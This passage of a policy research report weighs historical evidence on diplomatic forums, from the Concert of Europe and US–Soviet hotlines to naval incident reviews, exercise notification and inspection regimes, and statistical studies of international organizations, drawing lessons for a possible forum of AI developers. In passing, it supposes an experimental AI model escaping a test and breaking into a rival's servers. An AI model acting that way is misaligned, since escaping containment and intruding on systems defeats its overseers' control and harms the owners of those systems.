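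Lindley finds no evidence that the Concert's conferences spread this misinformation, because Metternich mostly used letters and private meetings. That is slightly generous to the conferences, since Metternich told Alexander more such stories at the Congress of Verona later that year. Alexander's beliefs became less accurate and he held back, so a peaceful outcome does not prove that rivals have come to understand each other. An AI developer might likewise slow down because a competitor had exaggerated a danger at a meeting. That developer would probably be harder to convince the next time, even if the danger was real.

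Talks over the 1820 revolt in Naples exposed a split among the great powers. Austria wanted to crush the revolt, and Russia called a congress at Troppau, to which Britain and France sent only observers. The British observer came back from a trip to Vienna to find that Austria, Prussia and Russia had signed a declaration supporting force against revolutionary states. Britain and France refused to sign. After similar arguments about a revolt in Spain, the new British foreign secretary, George Canning, welcomed a return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all".

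The declaration made the division more explicit and more bitter, but the other powers already knew that Britain opposed such interventions. Lindley therefore doubts that the Concert added much information during either revolt. A joint statement that only some members of an AI forum will sign could likewise turn a difference that everyone had tolerated into a public quarrel.

### Easier bargaining, but little reassurance

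Lindley rates an effect "strong" when it was clear, very influential, and would have been hard to produce without the forum. A "moderate" effect played a visible part alongside other causes. There was no evidence from Greece for any effect in this table.

| Effect | Poland and Saxony | Naples and Spain | Belgium | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum increased transparency | Strong | Weak | Moderate to weak | Moderate |
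| Information corrected excessive optimism | Strong | Not rated | Moderate in 1831, moderate to weak in 1832 | Moderate |
| Clearer positions reduced conflict | Strong | Not rated | Moderate to weak | Moderate |
| Clearer positions increased conflict | Strong | Moderate to weak | Moderate to weak | Moderate |

Clarifying positions could both raise and lower the risk of war, often in that order. In the disputes over Saxony and Belgium, each side first learned how far apart they were, which raised the danger, and then learned what the other would do about it, which ended the crisis. The Concert's members got through the first stage safely, but a forum's design does not guarantee that.

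Lindley found almost no evidence that the Concert calmed unwarranted fears, the benefit that supporters of forums mention most. He did find two hopeful remarks by Castlereagh. In 1814 Castlereagh expected joint discussion to remove "causes of irritation", and in 1816 he said that meeting had reduced what would otherwise have been a "cloud of prejudice and uncertainty". But Lindley could not identify any particular fear that the meetings had removed, or show that Castlereagh's argument had persuaded other states to join.

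He concludes that forums "make power politics easier". They let states issue threats, form coalitions and find out who will give way faster than by courier. This helps because a state that learns in time that it will lose may avoid a war. But races like the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model spread through fear, and the Concert offers little support for the idea that a forum would reduce that fear.

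The choice of cases may partly explain this result. Lindley studied five crises, so his cases would not include any meeting that prevented a crisis by quietly removing a false fear. His finding is therefore stronger evidence about what forums do once rivals are already in conflict than about what they do beforehand.

### Norms, power or information

Other scholars give information little weight in explaining the Concert. The optimists credit norms, or shared expectations about how a great power should behave. Lindley cites the historian Paul Schroeder, who sees the Concert as a revolution in international politics, and Jervis, who called it the "best example of a security regime", meaning an institution through which states cooperate to prevent war. On this view, the powers restrained themselves because they had come to value moderation, consultation and the stability of Europe as a whole.

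Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, gives a recent version of this argument. He says the members treated one another as equals, agreed to consult when war threatened, and gave up intervening without at least majority consent. He thinks they mostly kept these norms, though they broke them at times. *The Conduct of Conduct*, a paper on how the Concert worked in practice, also treats the great powers' efforts to manage one another's behavior as important.

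Pessimists about the Concert attribute the peace to power. Korina Kagan studied how the Concert handled Greece and other disputes over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841. She found so much self-interested maneuvering that she thinks believers in security institutions have lost their best example. Matthew Rendall explains Russia's conduct during the Greek revolt by the balance of power, though he accepts that the great powers were broadly content with Europe as it was. If so, they had less to fight about, and norms and meetings may explain little of the peace.

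Schroeder and Lindley disagree about Saxony. Schroeder says that the powers tried balance-of-power tactics there without success, and that Russia made Prussia compromise to save the alliance. Lindley replies that Russia itself had endangered the alliance, and that in Schroeder's own account Russia won in Poland through its "big battalions". An explanation based on power also fits the secret treaty better, because Russia changed course straight after learning of it.

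Greece is a better case for the optimists. Schroeder points out that Alexander gave up a chance of material gain on moral grounds. Henry Kissinger portrayed him as Metternich's dupe. Lindley takes a position between the two and concedes that this is one of the clearest cases of a Concert norm changing what a state did. But Metternich used the norm deceptively to stop a rival from expanding. At a forum, an AI company could similarly remind a competitor of its promises while ignoring its own.

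Lindley counts Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, who edited *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency* (2000), among the scholars who argue that transparency can worsen tensions, make bargaining harder and even lead to conflict. Transparency did worsen tensions over Naples, Saxony and Belgium. None of these crises ended in a war among the great powers, so the Concert doesn't confirm that transparency can lead to conflict. In Saxony, though, the same flow of information that ended the crisis had first brought the powers close to war, and Alexander might have responded to news of the treaty by calling up more troops.

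### How much the comparison can show

Lindley's study is better designed than most histories of the Concert because it includes a comparison with what states managed without a forum. But the comparison relies on a single earlier crisis, the partition of Poland, and the great powers avoided fighting one another then too. The main difference he finds is speed. The partition took about two and a half years to negotiate. With a forum, the Saxon dispute took a few months, but Belgium took almost nine years. He also could not establish how long the news of the Turkish silver took to reach Russia, so he has no exact baseline for his claim that a forum spreads information faster. Roads and diplomatic services had also improved in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference.

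In his later book, Lindley adds the war between Britain and France in North America in the 1750s. The two governments had different maps of the land they both claimed, and the governor of Massachusetts falsely reported that the French had begun to settle there. Lindley thinks a forum might have prevented the war. But Britain and France had set up a joint boundary commission in 1750, and it failed to reconcile the maps. A conference between only two rivals also can't save time by replacing many separate meetings.

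The ratings are Lindley's own judgments. All four "strong" ratings in his table, each for a different effect, come from the crisis over Poland and Saxony, so they don't confirm one another independently. That crisis also took place before the allies had promised to meet regularly. Hundreds of diplomats were living in the same city for months, and the Austrian secret police were opening their letters and searching their wastepaper baskets. Delegates to an AI forum who meet for two days every quarter would have far fewer chances to learn about one another.

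Another reader might have rated the evidence differently, and Lindley himself later did. In the article, he rated the support for corrected optimism and for successful bargaining as moderate. In the book, he merges them into one hypothesis and rates the support for it as moderate to strong. He also raises three of the ratings for Belgium by a step or half a step, although his account of events there is almost the same.

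The long peace after 1815 does not settle whether such forums work either. Müller counts two periods of about forty years without a war between great powers and credits them largely to the Concert's norms and joint pressure. But he also says the Concert grew out of exhaustion after decades of fighting, which could explain both the meetings and the peace. He reports that the Concert met most often between 1849 and 1869, a period that included the Crimean War and the wars of Italian and German unification, because its members saw the danger and tried to contain it. Counting meetings would therefore make the Concert look like a cause of war. An AI forum that met more often after each accident could look harmful for the same reason.

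The Concert's main advantage was speed, which AI developers have less need for. The head of one company can phone another in a minute, and the press reports many of their plans within days. A forum would therefore add more between developers in hostile countries, who have little other contact, than between companies in the same city. Lindley suspects that a forum mostly passes on the attitudes its members bring to it. Members who already wanted restraint might use it to arrange that, but he found no sign that better information made anyone less selfish.

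The Concert did least about the problem that most resembles an AI race, the arms race of its later decades. Müller says it found no way to deal with this race, in which new technology kept changing what a modern army needed. Russia, powerful but technologically behind, proposed limits. Britain was among those that resisted, because it wanted a free hand overseas. The governments had been meeting for generations by then, but more information about Russia would not have changed what Britain wanted to do with its forces.

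## Military hotlines, notification schemes and regular contacts since 1963

The Concert's diplomats gained a great deal from meeting because their letters took weeks to arrive. In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, their leaders still couldn't communicate quickly. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long private letter that hinted at a settlement. American embassy staff in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and cable it in sections, and the whole text reached Washington about twelve hours after the embassy received it. The next morning, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one to answer. When Khrushchev finally agreed to remove the missiles, he announced it on the radio to save time.

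Over the following decades, the two sides set up a hotline, rules for their navies and advance notice of large troop exercises. Many of these were confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or regular contact that are meant to show that one's activity is not hostile. Some rested on binding agreements, unlike an informal forum, but none let one side inspect the other until 1986. Each superpower could still check much of what the other said with its own satellites, ships and spies, so these contacts rarely depended on talk alone.

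### The hotline and the Six-Day War

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed it to American officials. Negotiations stalled until after the Cuban crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline was an incident channel, a direct line for warning or questioning a rival about a dangerous event. Its planners chose a teletype, which sends typed text, over a telephone because on a call a leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might make a mistake.

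Neither side used the hotline in a crisis for almost four years. According to The Liberty Incident, a website about a 1967 attack on an American ship, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not know the American terminal was in the Pentagon until the first urgent message arrived. He then had the line extended to the White House.

That message came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and it held the United States responsible for restraining Israel. Neither government had used the hotline in the previous three weeks, when it might have done the most good. On 12 May, the Soviet leadership had falsely told Egypt that Israeli troops were gathering on the Syrian border. Egypt then sent its army into the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel considered an act of war. Simon and Simon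 found that Soviet officials answered American approaches in those weeks with general assurances of peaceful intentions, and later with threats.

Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin's first hotline message called for an end to the fighting and for American pressure on Israel, but proposed no Soviet action. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviets drafted it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies, which would mean that Moscow used the hotline to stall. They concede, however, that Moscow may not have known what was happening on the other fronts.

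The next day, President Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American planes had joined the attack on Egypt. He invited Kosygin to check for himself, writing "you know where our carriers are". Kosygin had never believed the story, but Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American involvement, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. A partly censored American intelligence report, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, also describes the Soviets as closely watching American and British forces. Johnson's denial therefore changed Soviet conduct in a case where Soviet sailors could confirm it. But Kosygin didn't tell Johnson what they had found, so American diplomats kept refuting a charge Moscow had already abandoned.

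The hotline worked best on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American surveillance ship, killing 34 people, according to a news report carried by Nordot. Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces racing to the scene were not moving against Soviet ships. Kosygin first heard of the attack from this message. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Johnson had no obvious reason to lie, and the Soviet fleet would soon have seen where the Americans were going. An AI developer might similarly warn a rival that an experimental model had escaped from a test and was attacking the rival's servers. The rival could confirm this in its own logs.

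Fast communication between leaders helped less when their own organizations were slow. On the night of 5 June, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, settled its cease-fire terms at about three in the morning, but Kosygin's message did not go out for another ten hours. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations (UN) in New York was left waiting for instructions until a deputy foreign minister ignored security rules and telephoned him on an open line. When the ambassadors reached an agreement that evening, Kosygin used the hotline to inform Johnson, who already knew. After an accident, the heads of two AI companies might likewise have nothing reliable to tell each other until their engineers worked out what had happened.

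On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take any necessary action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to Syria, expecting the Soviets to notice, but made no threat over the hotline. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire and did not intend to take Damascus. The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Johnson asked Kosygin to contact the Syrian government, and Kosygin did. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

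This exchange let Johnson correct a fear about Damascus, but the same hotline had just carried an ultimatum. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level-headed decisions in Washington, and they also see a danger in the hotline's speed. Moscow had told a Soviet intelligence officer to find out over lunch with an American official how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union intervened, but the crisis was almost over by the time they ate. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly, the officer's report would have come too late to restrain anyone.

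According to Nordot's report, the hotline was used again during the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973. On 23 October, Brezhnev used it to complain to President Nixon that Israel was breaking a cease-fire. The following night, he sent a graver message through his ambassador in Washington, warning that the Soviet Union might act alone. Nixon's advisers responded by raising the alert level of American forces worldwide, which they expected Soviet intelligence to detect. The Soviet Union did not send troops, but it is still unclear whether it had meant to. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the hotline corrected a miscalculation, and the most important signals were sent by other routes.

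### Navies that could watch each other

The Soviet navy grew quickly in the 1960s and began to follow American ships around the world. Soviet and American crews harassed one another and practiced attacks at close range. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions serious collisions in April 1970 and October 1971. Naval officers from both countries then drafted the Incidents at Sea Agreement in only two nine-day rounds of talks, and their governments signed it in May 1972.

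Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists the main rules of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must stay well clear of one another, avoid hindering the other side's formations and keep away from busy shipping lanes when they maneuver. Surveillance ships must keep a distance that avoids the risk of collision. The agreement also bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft and reports incidents through naval attachés at the embassies. Delegations meet once a year to review the agreement. The United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, whose safety depends on staying hidden.

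The annual review has no power to inspect ships or punish a navy. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian Winkler (2022) describes how it survived a severe test in 1980. Four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS Harlan County to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review existed to deal with violations.

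The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued every year under President Reagan. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union, since he served in a government that was deeply suspicious of it.

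A widely repeated count puts serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. But relations were also improving when the agreement came into force, the Vietnam War was ending, and Soviet crews were gaining experience far from home. Captains may also have reported incidents differently once there was a yearly meeting to discuss them. Lehman's examples are better evidence than the totals because they link a specific complaint to a specific change, but they come from one side's account.

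Unlike participants in many forums, delegates to the reviews were arguing about events that both sides had witnessed. The crew of a harassed ship had seen the other ship approach and could photograph it. The navies could also retaliate at sea if the talks failed. AI companies could hold similar reviews of conduct that the injured party can record, such as a rival's attempts to copy its models by sending them millions of queries, but reviews would be less useful for secret training runs.

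### Troop exercises announced without inspections

In 1975, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek 1998) describes its military measures, which neutral states had wanted more than the superpowers did. A state that planned maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops was to tell the others 21 days in advance. It could choose whether to invite observers, and the Act did not provide for verification.

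The Helsinki measures were supposed to reduce the fear that a military exercise might be the start of a surprise attack. But an attacker could announce an invasion force as an exercise, and a neighbor that trusted the announcement would be less alert than if there had been none. Darilek says the measures could not solve this problem.

By November 1975, NATO had given notice of seven maneuvers and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had given notice of none, according to Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament. The British defense secretary knew of no Warsaw Pact exercise large enough to require notice. By March 1978, NATO had announced seven exercises of more than 25,000 troops since Helsinki and the Warsaw Pact had announced six, according to Hansard (1978).

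These similar totals do not show that either side was open. Declassified cables described by Unredacted (2014), a blog about government secrecy, show American officials looking for ways to avoid giving notice of Reforger, a large NATO exercise. They hoped to call it a "movement", for which notice was voluntary, instead of a "maneuver". Unredacted (2014) also quotes a State Department cable suggesting that two exercises the Soviets announced may have involved well under 25,000 troops. The Soviets might have announced them to improve their record of compliance. AI developers could likewise report many minor accidents to a forum and relabel serious ones to avoid reporting them.

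The most serious dispute concerned Zapad-81, a Soviet exercise held while the trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule in Poland. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), the Soviet Union gave notice on 14 August, exactly 21 days before the exercise began. But it did not say how many troops or what types of units would take part, and Western diplomats who asked in Moscow learned nothing more. Hansard (1982) records the British government's complaint that the notice lacked details the Final Act required. Soviet press reports suggested a force of about 100,000, and the Soviet Union invited no foreign observers.

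The notice told other governments when and roughly where the exercise would be, but not how large. They could only protest and rely on the press and their own intelligence for the rest. Even full compliance would not have protected Poland from pressure. Darilek says the Soviet Union used exercises and troop deployments near the Polish border that year to intimidate reformers. Yet an earlier NATO report (1981), from that spring, found no evidence that Soviet activity around Poland had required notice.

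### Inspections after 1986

The same 35 states adopted stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. The figures below come from Darilek and from the US State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
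| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Required above 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 kilometers from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspections | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |

States also had to give a year's notice of exercises involving more than 40,000 troops, and two years' notice of those involving more than 75,000. They had no right to refuse an inspection. Darilek explains that if a would-be attacker admits inspectors, they may notice its preparations, and if it turns them away, the refusal is a warning. Under the Helsinki rules, by contrast, the Soviet Union could give a vague answer about Zapad-81 without that proving anything.

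The first American inspection, in 1987, confirmed accurate Soviet information that the Americans had not believed. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise near Minsk with 15,000 troops, too few to require observers. American intelligence knew that parts of two divisions were taking part and suspected a larger number. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reports that four American officers spent two days traveling around the area by jeep and Soviet helicopter. They could not enter command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the Soviet Union had reported the figure honestly.

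A West German officer told the newspaper that NATO's observers had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces. He cared more that the Soviets had kept to the agreement without arguing. The visits were designed to count soldiers, but their main benefit may have been to show NATO that the Soviets intended to keep their promises.

Compliance was good in the following years. Hansard (1988) lists nine inspections by April of that year, four by the Soviet Union and East Germany and five by the United States and Britain, none of which found a violation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1989) judged that states had observed the rules much better than one might have expected. According to Hansard (1990), inspections had become routine by December of that year.

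The contrast with the Helsinki years suggests that verification helped, but verification wasn't the only thing that changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. He may have accepted inspectors because he had less to hide, in which case the Soviet Union might have given more honest notices without them. The Stockholm rules also covered far more exercises, so states had more chances to build a good record. The rules still left gaps, such as allowing a state to announce a large exercise only when it began if the exercise was a surprise alert for its own troops. Darilek thought such an exercise could still frighten a neighbor in a crisis.

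Outside intelligence was as important for the inspections as it had been for the hotline. Inspectors could make only three visits a year to any country, so they needed satellites and other sources to decide where to look. Such intelligence is still important where governments distrust official figures. Before the Russian and Belarusian exercise Zapad-2025, Belarus said it would cut the planned 13,000 troops by almost half. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front* (2025) says the two governments carefully calibrated what they released, and for comparison cites a Lithuanian intelligence estimate of 8,000 troops in Belarus and up to 30,000 overall.

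An AI forum that asked members to announce large training runs would resemble the Helsinki scheme. A developer could give notice on time, leave out how much computing power it would use, and say it had complied. Rivals might learn more from electricity use, chip purchases and staff who changed jobs. Without inspectors, members would have little reason to be truthful, and rivals little reason to believe them, unless those sources were good enough to expose a false announcement.

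### When a rival does not answer

In January 1998, the United States and China agreed to hold consultations on safety at sea and in the air. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the arrangement provided for annual meetings, but it lacked that agreement's detailed rules. In December 2000, the United States complained to China that Chinese fighters were flying dangerously close to American surveillance planes, but the flights and interceptions continued. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

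American officials complained that Chinese officials did not return their calls in the first hours. The two countries gave opposite accounts of which plane had turned into the other. The consultations had included a clear warning about the danger, and there is little sign that either side had misunderstood the other's position. The United States wanted to fly near the Chinese coast, and China wanted it to stop. Better information could not settle that dispute, though agreed rules for keeping a safe distance might have prevented the collision.

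China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister that day, but China declined. It later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries agreed to restore military contacts that November.

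A government may have good reasons not to answer a call. Refusing is an easy way to protest, especially if the caller wants the conversation more. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to seat belts for a speeding driver, because safer encounters make it easier for American ships and planes to keep coming close to China. Similarly, in Meirowitz and colleagues' model of peace talks, talks that make disputes less dangerous can encourage states to arm. On this view, China deliberately preserves some risk to deter the United States, and a better telephone line would not persuade it to answer.

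Officials may also stay silent because they don't yet know what happened, or because nobody has authorized them to speak. An early statement can commit a government to a story that later proves false. If an AI company's model broke into a rival's network, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, even if a quick explanation would calm the rival. The same reasons could leave the planned US–China incident channel for AI unused when it was most needed.

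Western governments have withheld contact too. NATO and Russia set up the NATO–Russia Council in 2002 to discuss security as equals. NATO suspended the Council's meetings for several months after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. After Russia annexed Crimea, the Council did not meet for almost two years from June 2014. When members suspend a forum to punish one another, they cannot use it in the crises they created it for. The Americans who went to Moscow in 1980 avoided this problem by cancelling only the dinners and still holding the meeting.

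The NATO-Russia Council met on 12 January 2022, when Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. Russia demanded that NATO stop expanding, and the allies refused. Russian officials denied planning to invade, but the invasion began six weeks later. The meeting made the two sides' positions clear, but allied governments learned more about the coming attack from satellite images and intelligence than from Russian diplomats. Russia also seems to have badly underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight. The Council was unlikely to correct that mistake, because Ukraine was not a member and Russia had little reason to believe warnings from Ukraine's supporters.

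### Pugwash and unofficial experts

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also met without representing their governments. The first such conference took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued since. Participants couldn't make promises for a government, but many advised one, so they could try out ideas that officials were not ready to propose.

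In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested checking a nuclear test ban with sealed automatic instruments, which they called "black boxes". These would record tremors inside each country and help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Khrushchev offered to accept a few. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests. It covered the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could detect most explosions from outside the other's territory.

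Supporters of Pugwash also credit it with helping to persuade the Soviet Union that defenses against nuclear missiles were dangerous, because a rival would respond by building more missiles. Kosygin rejected this argument when he met Johnson in June 1967, but in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such defenses. However, American officials had also been making the argument directly, and both governments had other reasons to limit missile defenses, which were expensive and unreliable.

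Many accounts of Pugwash's influence come from people who took part. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend, so an American could seldom be sure whether a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion or delivering a message. The black boxes are stronger evidence of influence because the idea came up at a meeting and appeared in a leader's letter within months. It spread partly because engineers could judge whether the instruments would work even if they did not trust the people who proposed them. Researchers from rival AI companies might similarly design devices to monitor computing power, although their employers would still have to agree to install them.

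## Statistical studies of international organizations and conflict

The hotline and the naval reviews are individual cases. For each one that seems to have helped, there is another, such as the Hainan collision, in which earlier talks achieved little. Political scientists have looked for a general pattern by comparing thousands of pairs of states, to see whether those that belong to more of the same international organizations have fewer military disputes.

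### How the studies work

In a typical dataset, each row describes one pair of states in one year, such as Greece and Turkey in 1975, and records whether a new militarized dispute began between them, meaning that at least one threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. Researchers count disputes because wars are too rare to analyze. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010), in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, found only 21 wars between 1950 and 2000. In their largest sample for those years, a new dispute began in 1,669 of 55,048 rows, or about 3 percent.

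Each row also records how many intergovernmental organizations the two states shared. These counts usually come from the academic project Correlates of War, whose *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* (2019) covers memberships up to 2014. In the middle half of Shannon and colleagues' sample, a pair shared between 17 and 36 organizations.

The researchers then estimate whether disputes become rarer as the number of shared organizations rises. Two rich democracies may share many organizations and seldom quarrel, but they may also trade heavily and belong to the same alliance, which could explain why they seldom quarrel. Studies therefore control for some of these factors, including regime type, trade, alliances, distance and relative power, in effect comparing pairs that are alike in those respects. Similarly, if Companies A and B attend the same forum and have the same main investor, a researcher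 would want to compare them with two companies that share an investor but no forum.

Shannon and colleagues credit Russett, Oneal and Davis with starting this line of research in 1998, when they argued that shared memberships in international organizations make disputes between states less likely. Some later studies found that shared memberships reduced disputes, while others found that they increased disputes or made no difference. One likely reason for the mixed results is that a simple count of shared memberships gives a postal union the same weight as a military alliance.

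### Which organizations prevent disputes

In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) distinguished organizations with little institutional structure from those with stronger structures and a security mandate. According to Shannon and colleagues' summary, only the most structured organizations and those concerned with security made disputes less likely to begin. The estimated effect of all shared memberships combined depended on how the researchers set up the model.

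Boehmer and colleagues' explanation resembles the theory of credible signals. If an organization can impose sanctions, a member that keeps fighting despite them shows that it cares a great deal about the dispute. A body that only consults gives its members no such way to prove their resolve, so they would have to rely on private warnings, like Germany's to Russia in 1876.

This result is discouraging for informal forums, though it is not a direct test of them. Many organizations with little structure deal with matters that states would never fight over, so one would not expect them to prevent disputes. A forum of rival AI developers would discuss what its members compete over, but it would lack the structure of the more effective organizations.

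Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, found that organizations made up largely of democracies reduced conflict. They proposed that such organizations help members make credible commitments, settle disputes and absorb shared norms. A forum that included both the American and Chinese governments would not be of this kind. Of the three mechanisms, only absorbing shared norms could easily work through talk alone.

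### Preventing disputes and shortening them

Shannon and colleagues studied how often disputes began and how many days they lasted. They counted shared memberships in three ways. The first included all organizations. The second included five they considered able to provide information about members' capabilities and resolve: the European Union, NATO, the UN, the Warsaw Pact and the Western European Union, a defense alliance. The third included 27 they considered able to help members commit to a settlement, for example by brokering talks or sending peacekeepers.

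| Shared memberships counted | Did fewer disputes begin? | Did disputes end sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| All organizations | No clear effect | Yes |
| Five "information" organizations | Yes | No clear effect |
| 27 "commitment" organizations | No clear effect | Yes |

Shared memberships had a fairly large effect on how long disputes lasted. If a pair of states had 36 organizations in common instead of 17, the share of disputes lasting at least 100 days fell by about 5 percentage points. Going from 11 to 48 lowered it by about 10 points. Shared memberships also shortened disputes in which people died, but did not make such disputes rarer.

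Shannon and colleagues conclude that organizations shorten disputes by helping states commit to peace rather than by giving them information. They reason that fighting reveals more about an opponent than an organization can, and that members withhold information that would weaken their bargaining position. In 1969, for instance, El Salvador began to withdraw its troops from Honduras after the Organization of American States threatened it with sanctions, a threat no informal forum could have made.

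The middle row of the table is only limited evidence that information prevents conflict, because all five of the "information" organizations are also on the list of 27 and so differ from the others in more than the information they provide. They have large bureaucracies that know a great deal about members' forces, and mandates to punish aggression among members. Three of the five are military alliances, and Shannon and colleagues' model of how disputes begin controls for democracy, power and distance but not for alliances or trade. NATO members may have had fewer disputes with one another because they had chosen the same side in the Cold War.

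The finding that information does not shorten disputes is also uncertain, because the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of the "commitment" organizations. The result in the first row depends on how the model controls for time. Shannon and colleagues normally control for the years since a pair's last dispute. When they controlled instead for the years since 1950, shared memberships appeared to make disputes less likely, but not when they controlled for both.

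A single pair of countries can noticeably affect such results. After 1992, disputes between two democracies lasted 155 days on average, compared with 128 for all other pairs. Without Greece and Turkey, the average for democracies falls to 130. Both countries had belonged to NATO since 1952, so their disputes also show that allies can keep quarreling even in an organization with ample military information.

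If organizations do shorten disputes, they may also encourage states to start them. Shannon and colleagues found no evidence either way, but they note that leaders might take more risks if they expect an organization to rescue them from a losing fight. This is the same danger as in the model where talks that settle disputes make arming more attractive.

### Connections through third parties

Other researchers object to counting only the organizations that two states share. Every organization in these datasets has at least three members, so two states that join one also form ties to third parties. Kinne (2013), in *IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes*, argues that such ties can reduce conflict, and compares states by how similar their memberships are. *The networked peace* examines clusters of states that share relatively many organizations.

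Suppose Companies A and B attend no forum together, but each often meets Company C. A could learn about B through C, though C might repeat only what suited it. A count of the forums that A and B share would not include this indirect contact.

Membership in international organizations can create inequality between states as well as contact. *Power Positions* uses network methods to show that membership sorts states into groups and establishes hierarchies of prestige, which shape conflicts between them. If the leading AI developers decided who could join a forum, they might gain influence over the rest, and a rival they excluded might see that as a hostile act.

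### How common informal bodies are

The membership data behind these studies cover formal organizations, which rest on treaties and have permanent staff, so a body like the Concert of Europe would not appear in them. Vabulas and Snidal defined informal organizations in *Organization without delegation* and later counted them in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020), finding 149 organizations of three or more states that held recurrent high-level meetings without a treaty or a secretariat. The Concert was the earliest, and most of the growth in their number came after 1980. The table compares them with formal organizations.

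| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned with security | 32% | 4% |
| Mainly concerned with broad political issues | 25% | 14% |
| Average number of members | 24 | 37 |
| Ended without becoming another kind of organization | 13% | 34% |

The last row probably overstates how durable informal bodies are. Many are young and have had less time to fail, and Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that they were more likely to find established bodies that left records. A forum that met for three years and then stopped could easily be missing from their data. Still, 94 of the 149 remained purely informal in 2017, at an average age of 19 years, so informality is often more than a first step towards a treaty.

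Vabulas and Snidal think states choose informal bodies for security issues because they want to keep control of their own decisions, speak in confidence and respond quickly when circumstances change. Members usually don't have to hold formal votes or keep written records, which encourages frank discussion but makes it harder to hold them to what they said earlier. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, senders were more truthful when their previous message was on record. An AI forum may therefore have to choose between encouraging frank discussion and keeping a record that encourages truthfulness.

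Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that domestic politics can also lead governments to prefer informality, either because they could not get a formal organization approved at home or because their negotiators have independence they want to keep. When states disagree about how formal a body should be, the more powerful ones have more say. An AI forum might therefore lack inspectors because its strongest member didn't want any, even if the others did.

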